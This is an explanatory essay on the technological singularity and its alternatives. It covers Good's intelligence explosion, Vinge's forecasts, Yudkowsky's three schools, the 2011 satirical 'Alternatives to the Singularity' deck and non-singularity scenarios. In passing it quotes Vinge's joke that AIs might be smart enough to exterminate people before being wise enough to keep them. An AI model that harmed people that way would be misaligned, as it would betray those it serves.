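# Alternatives to the Technological Singularity: Other Futures for AI and the Case for Imagining Them

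## What is the singularity, and why have people looked for alternatives to it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change would be too fast, or too strange, for people living before it to foresee. In most versions, artificial intelligence causes it, because once machines are better than people at designing machines, the speed of human thought no longer limits progress. The word dates back to a 1958 obituary. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its usual form in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped popularize it in 2005.

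Many critics have attacked the singularity as bad forecasting, or as religion expressed in technical terms. Some futurists and novelists worried instead that the idea had kept people from imagining other futures, a concern that even someone who thinks a singularity is likely can share. In 2011, several of them began writing down alternatives.

### From an obituary to a date

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later writers usually credit the phrase to von Neumann, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls it a forecast. Ulam's text does not fully support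 either claim. He was paraphrasing and did not say which of the two men used the word, and his sentence gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

The idea of the singularity is older than the term. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected the curve of progress to become vertical by 2025 at the latest.

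In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

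Good argues that each generation of machine could design a better one, but he gives no reason to think the next improvement will come sooner than the last, or be as large. Without some premise of that kind, progress could just as well be slow.

Vinge coined the term "technological singularity". The *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints his recollection that it came to him on a panel in 1982, and the entry's earliest printed example is a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In that piece, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He also wrote that a novelist who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world stays intelligible.

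Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved very steadily, so he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

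Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen next. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world. Humans run the trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran them faster still would be as far from us as we are from other animals. He saw superhuman minds as the real difference between his view and von Neumann's. Without them, he thought, ordinary progress would produce a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed, and he did not count that as a singularity.

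He also thought nobody could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Yet in the same essay he allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress could level off before closing the gap. In 2010, in notes for a talk called *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge kept his dates and described the singularity as the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome.

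Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) changed both the predicted date and what was predicted. As Fisher and Severini summarise it, he expected human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He based the date on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off.

### Three claims under one word

By this point the word "singularity" covered several independent ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), giving each school a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

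| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could predict them, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
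| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | The loop runs away to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that would be impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. They are also assuming a steady pace, which would not last under the strong explosion claim because research would by then run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three ideas together into "Singularity paste". Much of the argument about the singularity does go wrong in this way, with one side attacking predictions of smooth growth while the other defends the idea of feedback loops.

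The event-horizon claim takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. This example doesn't support the strong version of the claim, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict very well who will win. Someone can be ignorant of the steps and still know something about the outcome and about what comes beforehand. Vinge (2011) sensibly limited the claim in *The Technological Singularity*, telling an audience of librarians that the world afterwards will probably be incomprehensible, but that people can track the approach to the singularity and influence how it goes.

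Yudkowsky's account of the intelligence explosion partly fills the gap in Good's argument by stating a threshold, which he borrows from nuclear fission. The process runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in all, counting itself, and then the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round of improvements is more than a hundred times as large as the first, and the process is still growing. A small difference in the average therefore determines whether there is an explosion, and Good's reasoning doesn't show whether the real average is above or below one.

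The number may also differ between parts of the process. Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software-only type would probably come first, since training a new model takes much less time than building a factory.

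Runaway growth, strictly defined, is faster than exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the quantity becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. No physical quantity can do this, so in the physical world runaway growth can only mean growth whose rate keeps rising until some limit stops it.

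It is quite possible to hold one of the three claims and reject another:

- Acceleration without a horizon. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating, and even that something beyond present-day minds will emerge. But as Eden reports, he denies that this would be a break in history. On a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank it above the earlier appearances of complex systems.
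- A horizon without an explosion. The conversation that Ulam recorded has this shape. Ordinary progress becomes so fast that nobody can see past it, and no machine has to design its successor.
- An explosion without prior acceleration. An economist might believe that technology as a whole has slowed for fifty years and still accept Good's argument, which does not rely on any historical trend.

### Forecasts, scenarios and the default future

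A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date attached so that others can later check it. Good's forecast about the twentieth century failed, and the period Vinge gave for his has a few years left. A scenario describes a possible future and need not carry a probability. Because it can't fail the way a forecast can, it is useful for thinking but also easy to abuse.

Foresight is the practice of preparing for several possible futures instead of predicting one. The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder calls it "designing against surprise" in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011). He explains that practitioners rarely write just one scenario. They usually write a set of four, because the common method of producing them is a two-by-two matrix.

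To see how the method works, suppose a university wants to plan for 2045. Its planners first choose a question, such as what the university should teach and to whom. They list the forces that could change the answer. Some, such as the number of adults over sixty in 2045, are nearly certain and go into every scenario unchanged. They then pick two uncertain forces that matter a great deal and do not simply move together. Each becomes an axis with two ends, and crossing the axes gives four cells.

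| | AI research still depends on people | AI systems design their successors |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions adopt AI slowly** | Most degrees look familiar | A few laboratories race ahead of everyone else |
| **Institutions adopt AI quickly** | Most occupations change within one career | A singularity, or something near it |

The planners then write a short history of how the world got from the present to each cell. Finally, they test the university's plans against all four. They keep the measures that make sense in every cell, and for the rest they note which early signs would show that one cell was becoming more likely.

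The weak point is the choice of axes. If planners never think of war, none of their four futures will include one, and they may assume they have considered all the possibilities because the grid looks neat.

They compare these futures, often without noticing, with the default future, which is the one that most people in a group assume will happen and plan for without examining it. A future that people have examined and judged likely is a forecast rather than a default. Defaults also depend on the group, since a software company and a pension fund may take quite different things for granted.

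### The complaint

The futures scholar Richard Slaughter thought his whole field had such a default. In *Futures beyond dystopia*, Slaughter (1998) argued that most stories and serious accounts of the near future fall into two groups. In one, growth continues and humanity sets out for the stars. In the other, which he thought dominant, civilisation collapses into violence and war with its machines. He called the pair the "binary future" and named the darker half after the film *Terminator 2*.

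His examples from fiction were two novels of the 1990s, Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* and William Gibson's *Idoru*. Slaughter admired how both convey what it would be like to live among such machines. But he found that the characters want what people want now, that technology drives nearly everything, and that neither book hints at a path to any other kind of future. He made a related complaint about *The Spike*, Damien Broderick's 1997 non-fiction book about a coming singularity. He thought it described the acceleration with great skill but left out the inner life of people and cultures altogether, and that its lesson amounted to a warning to pay attention or else.

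Schroeder later cited this article as a criticism of science fiction, but Slaughter also criticized professional methods, including scenarios, because they do not prompt their users to question underlying assumptions such as endless economic growth or the dominance of Western thinking. This is a deeper version of the problem with the axes, since a planner can vary two uncertainties without questioning their worldview.

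Two novels, a popular science book and a magazine article are thin evidence for a claim about "most" writing on the future. The claim is a critic's reading, and he did not count anything. His solution is also harder to accept than his criticism. He turned to the philosopher Ken Wilber, who wants to restore the interior and spiritual side of life to our picture of the world and believes that spirit drives evolution. Readers can agree that utopia and ruin are a poor pair of options without accepting Wilber's philosophy.

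Schroeder took up the argument in a guest post on fellow novelist Charles Stross's blog on 12 August 2011. He began with the danger of planning for a default future, using the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border in the 1930s and that German armour bypassed in 1940. He then described how a scenario becomes a default by growing more elaborate until it is a complete way of thinking, with its own culture, champions and institutions. Schroeder wrote that many people in foresight believed this had happened to the singularity, which had started as a shocking alternative to the orthodox view and had since become the orthodox view itself.

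If he was right, another scenario would not help, because people would judge it by the assumptions of the dominant one. A rival set of assumptions was needed, and he sketched one that he called the Rewilding, in which intelligence is not what drives change. He did not insist that it was true. He wanted a second perspective good enough for planners to use alongside the singularity, and preferably several more.

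When Schroeder described the singularity as a default, he was reporting an impression among his colleagues and gave no survey. His description is believable for science-fiction writers, futurists and part of the technology industry in 2011, but it looks much too strong for society at large. Fisher and Severini say that the Singularitarian movement eventually fell out of fashion, though they add that its assumptions still shape how many technical experts think. Vinge had predicted in his 1993 essay that the notion would loom larger over human affairs until it became a commonplace.

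The Maginot comparison is also not evidence against the singularity. Fortifying the most obvious route of attack was reasonable, and the disaster came from preparing too little for the other route. Likewise, someone who gives the singularity a probability of 60 per cent still has the other 40 per cent to plan for. Schroeder's argument for preparing for other futures therefore holds whether or not the singularity is likely.

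Vinge gave another reason for thinking about alternatives in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He observed that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, but that if it never comes, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. Long-range plans are therefore useful mainly in worlds without a singularity, so long-range planners should study those worlds even if they think them improbable. This argument depends on the event-horizon claim. If people can influence what follows a singularity by what they do beforehand, as Vinge himself came close to saying in 2011, then planning for that case is useful too.

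### Three kinds of alternative

People have meant different things by an alternative to the singularity, and the differences matter for what could count as evidence.

Some alternatives have no singularity, because superhuman machines prove impossible or much harder to build than expected, or because something else stops the process first. The futures in Vinge's 2007 talk are of this kind. They involve no intelligence explosion, so rapid progress in AI research bears directly on how plausible they are.

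Other alternatives to the singularity involve large change without runaway growth. In these futures, AI may become very capable and may transform work, science and government, but the pace depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, and on everything else that has to change along with it. Growth that keeps speeding up outside the laboratory would be much stronger evidence against such a future than a new benchmark record.

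The rest keep the singularity but dispute the usual account of it. In *Singularity Scenarios*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2009) wrote that machine intelligence was very likely possible, though probably a harder problem than enthusiasts supposed, and that he disagreed with them about what comes before and after a singularity. A joke version appeared in August 2011 in *Alternatives to the Singularity* (Raford, 2011), a slide deck that the futurist Noah Raford opened to anyone who wanted to contribute. One slide describes the "Crapularity", a runaway process without any superior intelligence, in which 3D printing, spam and micropayments combine to produce worthless objects that replicate out of control and bill their owners for it.

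## What did futurists do when they wrote "Alternatives to the Singularity" in 2011?

In 2011, Raford and many other contributors spent five days publicly making fun of the singularity. They filled a shared slide deck with 81 invented futures, each with a pun for a name and a few lines of description. Most are throwaway jokes, but a few remove one assumption from the singularity story and work out what remains. Critics later used one of these, the Crapularity, in serious writing about technology.

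### Five days in August

By 2011 the idea of the singularity had attracted institutional support and press coverage. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2009, with support from Google and NASA, to teach short courses to executives and technologists. In February 2011 *Time* ran a feature on Kurzweil by Lev Grossman.

*Grumpy, Happy Collaboration*, a participant's account of the deck, appeared on the blog of the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a research organisation in California. On 3 August, the participant received a Twitter message that Raford had addressed to four fellow futurists. It linked to an open Google document called "The Singularity is Boring". The title slide read "Alternatives to the Singularity", and the deck has gone by both names. The second slide gave a standard definition of the singularity, then added "Blah, Blah, Blah...What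 else is there?" The participant paraphrases the instructions as asking contributors to "take the piss" out of the concept.

Raford's deck ended with a template slide called the "Templateularity". Visitors could add a future in a minute or two by duplicating the slide, writing their own version of the singularity on the copy and signing it. Most entries therefore look alike, with a name ending in "-ularity", a caption that often begins "In which", and the contributor's Twitter handle. Contributors didn't have to give a date, a probability or any account of how their future would come about.

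Raford made several of the first slides, along with Justin Pickard, Scott Smith and Wendy Schultz. Stuart Candy, Jamais Cascio, Zhan Li and Chris Arkenberg joined next. Schultz called the experience "futurist crack". By the Thursday, the deck was nearing fifty slides and Google's server had begun to struggle. One contributor made a slide about the document corrupting his text as he typed. That day, Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic* and Maria Popova of the blog Brain Pickings shared the link with their large followings, and the new arrivals included believers in the singularity and people who did not get the joke.

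On the Friday morning, Raford archived the original and left a copy open, which had almost seventy slides when the IFTF writer posted. He closed the copy on Sunday 7 August. The last slide has a thank-you to everyone, a link to a back story and an announcement of a round of voting and comments. One of the jokes, the "Procrastularity", is about Raford himself, in which he creates a crowdsourced futures phenomenon to avoid finishing his PhD on crowdsourced futures phenomena. The joke may not be accurate about his PhD, but IFTF also describes him as a researcher in collaborative foresight, so the deck was at least close to his work.

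The IFTF writer is frank that he was annoyed by the singularity's advocates, in whom he saw messianic zeal, intolerance of criticism and "self-righteous earnestness". He declines to go into the arguments for or against the singularity itself. He was also annoyed that the popular media presented this kind of advocacy as futures work when it looked nothing like what he and his colleagues did. He says that the singularity was a "surrogate" for many of these frustrations. His motive was less lofty than the argument about default futures that Schroeder published five days after the deck closed. The two share a target, but Schroeder's argument isn't evidence of the deck's purpose.

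### What the 81 futures are made of

The deck has 81 named futures, not counting the template but including four labelled as variants of others. The table sorts them by what drives the change. Many slides could go in either of two rows, so the counts are rough.

| What drives the change | Entries | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Culture and media | 33 | Songularity: software that corrects a singer's pitch filters all human speech |
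| Markets and companies | 17 | Patentularity: firms patent everyday movements and sell licences to wave goodbye |
| States, war and politics | 14 | Brazilularity: governments hand public services over to IBM |
| Nothing in particular | 7 | What-eva-ularity: whatever happens, happens, and nobody really notices |
| Labour | 6 | Golgafrinchularity: software replaces middle managers and stops anything getting done |
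| Nature and animals | 4 | Fungularity: a vast fungus gets onto the internet and seizes industry |

About a dozen entries still include a thinking machine or an uploaded human mind, but no machine in them designs a better one. The contributors were mocking the singularity as a cultural product, with its celebrity, gadgets and promise of immortality, and they barely addressed Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil appears as a character several times. In one slide he is despondent in 2025 because the singularity has not happened, goes back to music, and discovers a note between B and C that uploads him into his own synthesizer system.

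The "Similarity" slide probably comes closest to a conceptual criticism. In it, all flavours of singularity grow so alike that no one can tell them apart, and the universe then melts into a pink macaron. The joke is more or less Yudkowsky's complaint about "Singularity paste".

### Six jokes and the assumptions they drop

Five of the six slides below are Pickard's, so they show one inventive contributor's best work more than the group's thinking.

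Pickard's Crapularity keeps the runaway growth of the usual Singularity story but replaces intelligence with rubbish. Printed junk bills its owner and fills the spare room, and the owner has to rent someone else's through Airbnb to store the rest. Pickard drops the assumption that a runaway process must improve something. In terms of Yudkowsky's threshold, each object can easily lead to more than one further object while nothing in the loop gets better at anything.

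Technology improves a great deal in the Singaporularity. Nanotechnology, new materials and desalination all work, and cheerful, disciplined, racially diverse pre-teens lead a worldwide campaign to engineer the climate, which solves climate change. Civil liberties are "surplus to requirements". But technology no longer sets its own course. Vinge thought competition would push every country in the same direction whatever laws it passed, whereas in this future a softly authoritarian state chooses the direction. Another contributor sharpened the point by reusing the slide's wording to describe a "GOPularity", in which the American right is in charge, there is a worldwide blitzkrieg over the debt ceiling, and fossil fuels and private surveillance spread.

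The Soylentularity is named after *Soylent Green*, the 1973 film in which the food turns out to be made of people. In this scenario, European newspapers reveal that the AI behind the singularity is really a continent of African children with mobile phones, who answer queries and solve simple equations on an assembly line for very little pay. Everyone pretends not to have noticed and goes on using it. Pickard questions whether the machine's intelligence is its own. The answer matters to the singularity, even if it makes no practical difference to users as long as they get their answers. The loop that Good described needs a designer that can double its speed every year, which people on an assembly line can't do.

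In the Synthespianularity, software that captures gesture and expression lets studios recreate every film star, living or dead. Out-of-work actors flood the American labour market, and a synthetic Marilyn Monroe appears in so many programmes and car insurance adverts that the public goes mad. The software only has to be cheap and good enough for adverts and television programmes. It doesn't have to understand acting or do it better than a person, so life changes with much less capable software than most singularity stories require.

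The technologist Mark Pesce proposed the Appularity, in which mobile apps keep getting better at delivering a burst of pleasure at the right moment, until everyone on the planet stares at their phones and ignores everything else. Then he adds, "Oh, wait. This has already happened..." Pesce has dropped the assumption that the great change is still to come and that people will recognise it when it does.

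In the Governmentularity, political institutions change at an accelerating pace, whereas most writing on the singularity describes technology racing ahead of governments that stay roughly as they are. Nation-states hollow out, and communities replace them with franchised flags, floating settlements and virtual polities that last for days. Eventually the Federated Territories of the Vatican impose trade sanctions on Vermont, the oil cartel OPEC and an online game, and nobody is quite sure who is responsible for what. This meets the definition's condition for an event horizon without any superhuman mind, because nobody living beforehand could foresee the politics of the following month.

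### Fifteen years later

Some of these look prophetic now. The best evidence for the Crapularity comes from dictionaries. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, and TechRadar's *Slop is the word of the year* quotes its definition, low-quality digital content that people usually produce in quantity with AI. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" the same year. Its definition, quoted in Verdict's *AI slop is the word of the year*, adds that the content often contains errors and is "not requested by the user", which is very close to the spirit of Pickard's slide.

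The details fit much less well. He was writing about printed objects, but the rubbish that arrived was text, pictures and video. It takes up people's attention, but it doesn't pile up in spare rooms or usually come with an itemised bill. The Crapularity also didn't involve AI. He was right about the general pattern, in which copying becomes nearly free and the need for quality no longer limits how much is made. Email users had already seen this happen with spam by 2011.

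The Soylentularity bears an uncomfortable, though partial, resemblance to work done in Kenya. *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers there, employed by an outsourcing firm, had labelled violent and sexual text for less than two dollars an hour so that OpenAI could filter such material out of ChatGPT. These workers were adults who prepared training data in advance, and the model then produced its answers without them, whereas in the slide the people are the computer. Amazon had used Pickard's closing phrase, "artificial artificial intelligence", since 2005 as a slogan for Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks.

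Tilly Norwood, a wholly synthetic "actress" that the producer Eline Van der Velden presented in September 2025 and the American actors' union condemned, partly resembles the Synthespianularity. But Norwood is a new character, not a revived star, and one much-criticised character is far from the collapse of the acting business.

None of this is evidence that the contributors could forecast. The deck holds 81 futures, and anyone looking back can pick the ones that did well. Suppose each had a one in twenty chance of looking true within fifteen years, and that the chances were independent. On average about four would then look true, and the probability of getting at least three would be nearly 80 per cent. Three good matches are therefore roughly what we should expect by luck from a long list of jokes. The real chance of finding three is higher still, because the reader also decides afterwards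 how loose a match to accept.

*Crapularity Aesthetics* (2018), by the critic and art theorist Florian Cramer, is a good example of how this goes wrong. Cramer wrote that many of the alternatives had since come true, and gave two examples. One was the Re-Bootularity, in which every future film is a reboot, prequel or sequel of an existing one. That hasn't literally happened, and people were complaining about Hollywood's reliance on such films long before 2011. The other was the Droneularity, in which armed drones spread from Pakistan to the Mexican border and then to the local car park. American drones were already flying in the first two places when the contributor wrote the slide. Cramer also put the number of alternatives at fifty, which makes the share that came true look higher than it is.

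Quite a few entries were exaggerated descriptions of the present. The Brazilularity slide sets a still from Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* next to a photograph of the real, IBM-powered operations centre in Rio de Janeiro in 2011. A reader commenting on Boing Boing's *Futurists try out less-boring, funnier Singularities* asked whether the Duolarity, in which beautiful people drink cocktails in walled cities among slums, wasn't "just what we usually call 'the present'". If a slide was true in 2011 and is still true today, its author observed the present well, which has some value, but didn't predict a change.

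A reader on MetaFilter's *Oh SNAPULARITY, Slavoj!* (2013) thought that at least 80 per cent of "the elements" in the deck were plausible. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a future needs all its elements together. If a future has three independent elements, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of getting all three is about one in two.

The deck also contains a few predictions whose dates have passed, and nobody mentions them. Everyone on Earth was supposed to be reading and editing the deck by late 2012. In August 2017, a network of a million simulated *New York Times* columnists would come online, in a parody of the computer in *Terminator 2*. By 2018, Reddit's ranking algorithm would become sentient and broadcast a 1990s party song forever. Counting these as failed forecasts would be as silly as counting the deck's lucky guesses as successes.

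### What became of the word "crapularity"

"Crapularity" later became a term of criticism, mainly through Cramer. In the same essay, he defines it broadly as everything that is about to go wrong in the singularity, and he sees it first in the art market. His examples include artworks stored unseen in museum depots and tax-free airport vaults, and *Forever Rose*, a digital photograph that ten buyers bought with cryptocurrency for more than a million dollars in February 2018. Another is CryptoKitties, a game of collectible virtual cats whose trade reached $3 million in late 2017 and clogged the Ethereum network it ran on.

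Cramer's more interesting suggestion is that the singularity relates to the crapularity as "socialism" did to the "real socialism" of the Eastern Bloc. In computing, people are promised redemption and meanwhile live with crashes, incompatible formats, endless updates, insecure gadgets and bots. This is a fair warning against judging a technology by what its promoters promise, but it is weak as a claim about the future. If crashing computers, museum storage and cartoon cats are all examples of the crapularity, it is hard to think of anything that would count as evidence against it. Nor can we infer from bad software in 2018 how good software will be in 2040.

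He applied the word to AI more directly, and with a tighter argument, in another essay of the same year, *Crapularity Hermeneutics* (Cramer, 2018). Hermeneutics is the study of how to interpret texts, and the essay examines what happens when computers analyse data as if no interpretation were needed. Cramer compares the analysts to the priests at Delphi, who had to turn an oracle's babble into a usable message. The priests knew they were interpreting, but software goes straight from capturing data to acting on it, which hides the choices people made along the way.

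His main illustration is Emmett Williams's 1962 performance piece *Counting Songs*, in which performers on stage counted the audience one by one. Audiences probably took it for absurd theatre, but the performers also wanted an exact headcount because they suspected, correctly, that the venue's manager was cheating them out of ticket money. Cramer (2024), in *Hermenêutica de Crapularity*, the Portuguese translation of the essay, calls the score a simple algorithm for capturing data. It worked because the performers had met this kind of cheating before and could decide in advance what to count. In a crisis that nobody had foreseen, such as a sudden loss of the right to perform abroad, the same procedure would still have produced numbers, but they would have been useless.

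He then turns to cases with more at stake. He cites the AI researcher Kate Crawford on Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and on predictive policing, where police rely on records of past policing and so send more officers back to the neighbourhoods they already watched. He also cites ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, which examined the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and concluded that the scoring software was biased against Black people. In a passage that the newsletter *summing up 92* reprints, Cramer attributes the problem to biased data, designers who build algorithms that treat the data as fact, and users who believe the result is objective.

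This returns to the point of Pickard's joke, since the harm comes from systems that people trust even though they are not very intelligent. The claim can also be checked case by case, unlike the broad version. But a person could accept all of Cramer's examples and still expect an intelligence explosion, because they don't show that more capable systems are impossible or far away.

The word never really caught on. *Postdigital* (Cramer and Jandrić, 2021), a journal interview with Cramer, lists it as a keyword, but the public took up "slop" instead. *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (Making Science Public, 2026) follows how quickly people have been coining new words from "slop", much as the deck's contributors did with "-ularity".

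Writers still use this form of joke, though its 2011 vocabulary has lasted less well. *AI Slopocalypse 2027* soon parodied *AI 2027*, a timeline of runaway AI that a group of forecasters published in 2025. The parody begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that companies advertise as a "personal dopamine curator", almost exactly where the Appularity left off. It also mocks the way such scenarios present their authority, by crediting its own best guess to science fiction, "vibes" and the ideology that pays its author's bills.

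### Can a joke count against a forecast?

One Boing Boing reader was unimpressed. He wrote that most people think "in lolz" and assume that an idea must be wrong because they can make fun of it. He expected the singularity in about 50 years.

He is right about the logic. People laughed at some ideas that turned out to be true and at others that turned out to be false, so the laughter is little evidence either way. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a related objection at more length in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). He was answering a magazine article that sorted futurists into four types, by whether they are optimists and whether they believe in a singularity. He complained that the article was meant to tell readers what to think about the future but never gave a real argument about it. The same complaint applies to the IFTF post,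 where the case against the singularity is a description of the people who believe in it. They may well be zealous and humourless, but that has no bearing on whether machines will be able to design better machines.

The deck has a decent but narrow defense. "The singularity is boring" is a complaint about how much attention the idea gets, and it can be fair even if the idea is true. A few of the slides can also serve as counterexamples. When someone claims that one thing *must* lead to another, a single coherent counterexample shows a gap in the reasoning, even if it is unlikely or silly. The Crapularity is a counterexample to the claim that runaway technology must mean runaway intelligence, and the Governmentularity is one to the claim that only a superhuman mind could make the future unpredictable.

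Such counterexamples don't weaken a claim about probability. Someone can say that an intelligence explosion is *likely*, given what AI systems can now do, without saying that it must happen. Nothing in the slides counts against that claim, which could only be challenged with evidence about the rate of progress or what limits it.

Another advantage of satire as a foresight method may be that it gets people to consider a future they would otherwise dismiss, which would be useful against a default as entrenched as the one Schroeder described. People can entertain a joke for a moment without giving up anything they believe. Satire also needs no axes or training, which is how the deck went from nothing to 81 futures in less than a week, where a planning team with a two-by-two matrix would have produced four. This case for the method is plausible but untested. Nobody measured whether the deck changed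 what its readers expected, and the believers who turned up on the Thursday don't seem to have changed their minds.

The method also has blind spots. The contributors came mostly through Twitter, and their futures are full of Apple, Reddit, Justin Bieber and Rupert Murdoch. The deck widened the range of causes much more than the range of outcomes. Very few of the futures are places where anyone would want to live, and satire leans heavily towards the collapse half of Slaughter's "binary future" because things going wrong are funnier.

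A planner has to remove the joke from a slide to get something useful out of it. Without the newspapers and the children, the Soylentularity becomes a question about which parts of an automated service depend on cheap human work, and what happens to the service if that work becomes expensive or the workers stop. The Synthespianularity becomes a question about which jobs are at risk from a machine that is worse than the people who do them now. An employer or a ministry could test a plan against either question. Many of the other slides are only puns, so someone would have to go through all 81 to find the useful ones. The round of voting and comments that Raford promised would have done roughly that.

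## What might the future look like if no singularity happens?

Most contributors to Raford's deck described their futures in two or three lines. Four writers worked out in more detail how the world might go on without a singularity. Vinge did this in 2007, the transhumanist philosopher Max More and Schroeder in 2009, and the novelist Charles Stross in 2011. Each dropped a different assumption: that programmers will learn to use ever faster machines (Vinge), that fast growth keeps getting faster (More), that intelligence drives change (Schroeder), and that people will want to build a machine with a will of its own (Stross). Schroeder notes in *Video* that he met with Vinge, Stross and the novelist Alastair Reynolds in February 2010 to discuss whether the singularity was credible.

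### Software that never catches up

Vinge gave his talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, on 15 February 2007 in the Long Now Foundation's seminars on long-term thinking, and he did not expect the futures he described to happen. In his slides he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, as he would again in 2010. That wording allows for a catastrophe being more likely than a singularity. Stewart Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, reports the stronger claim that a singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome of all. In the discussion afterwards, Vinge answered "About four hours" when Brand asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them around (Brand, 2007).

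His main alternative, the Age of Failed Dreams, starts with people who never figure out how to "do the software". Computers get faster, but programmers go on writing code much as they did in 2007. The rest follows in steps:

1. Companies start larger projects to use the extra power, and these fail more and more spectacularly. Some go so wrong that no amount of money can disguise it, and the owners walk away.
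2. Attempts at total automation fail worst. Human flight controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.
3. Customers stop paying for advanced hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fails even though no physical barrier is in sight.
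4. Basic research on materials stagnates too, partly because it depended on new generations of computers.
5. Simple, regular components such as data storage are the last to stop improving.

In Vinge's scenario, people have superb audiovisual entertainment and very large databases that no software can exploit. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do the inventions that would have needed it. In 2040, old nerds wander around their retirement homes asking where the singularity is. Vinge found some consolation in the thought that slower progress might let people catch up, and he quotes "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) gives an earlier version of the scenario, in which hardware and software reach an equilibrium and programmers then mostly choose between digging through old code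 and rewriting what already exists.

Everything here depends on the first step, which AI systems have overtaken. Jack Clark's *Import AI 458* (2026) lists some of the milestones: language models passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and co-authored new mathematical proofs in 2025. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, but other companies' models earned the olympiad results.

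Programmers achieved this kind of competence without learning to write it by hand, which let them avoid the problem Vinge described. They built neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers, and let an automatic procedure tune those numbers on huge amounts of text and other data. With this method, more hardware leads fairly directly to more ability, so companies wanted more chips at the point where Vinge's scenario requires demand to fall.

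In the 2005 version, he expected memory and signal-processing chips to keep improving after everything else had levelled off. That list looks odd now, because signal processing consists largely of repeated multiplication and addition, and so does running a neural network. The big databases that nobody could exploit became training data.

A weaker form of the scenario is still possible. If training larger networks stopped being worthwhile, chip buyers would have no reason to upgrade, and steps three to five could still follow. No one has yet shown that fully automatic systems can run something like air traffic without rare, enormous failures. The sign of this future would be a fall in orders for advanced chips that lasts many years while engineers still know how to make better ones; a stock market crash would not be enough. An electricity shortage would point to a different future, because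 no physical limit holds back progress in Vinge's scenario.

### Vinge's longer futures

Vinge then asked what could happen over tens of thousands of years if humanity survives this century without a singularity. He drew graphs that plotted technology against population, with no time axis, so that all of human history becomes a single line on which the Black Death is barely visible. He thought that too many people or too much destructive power would probably be disastrous.

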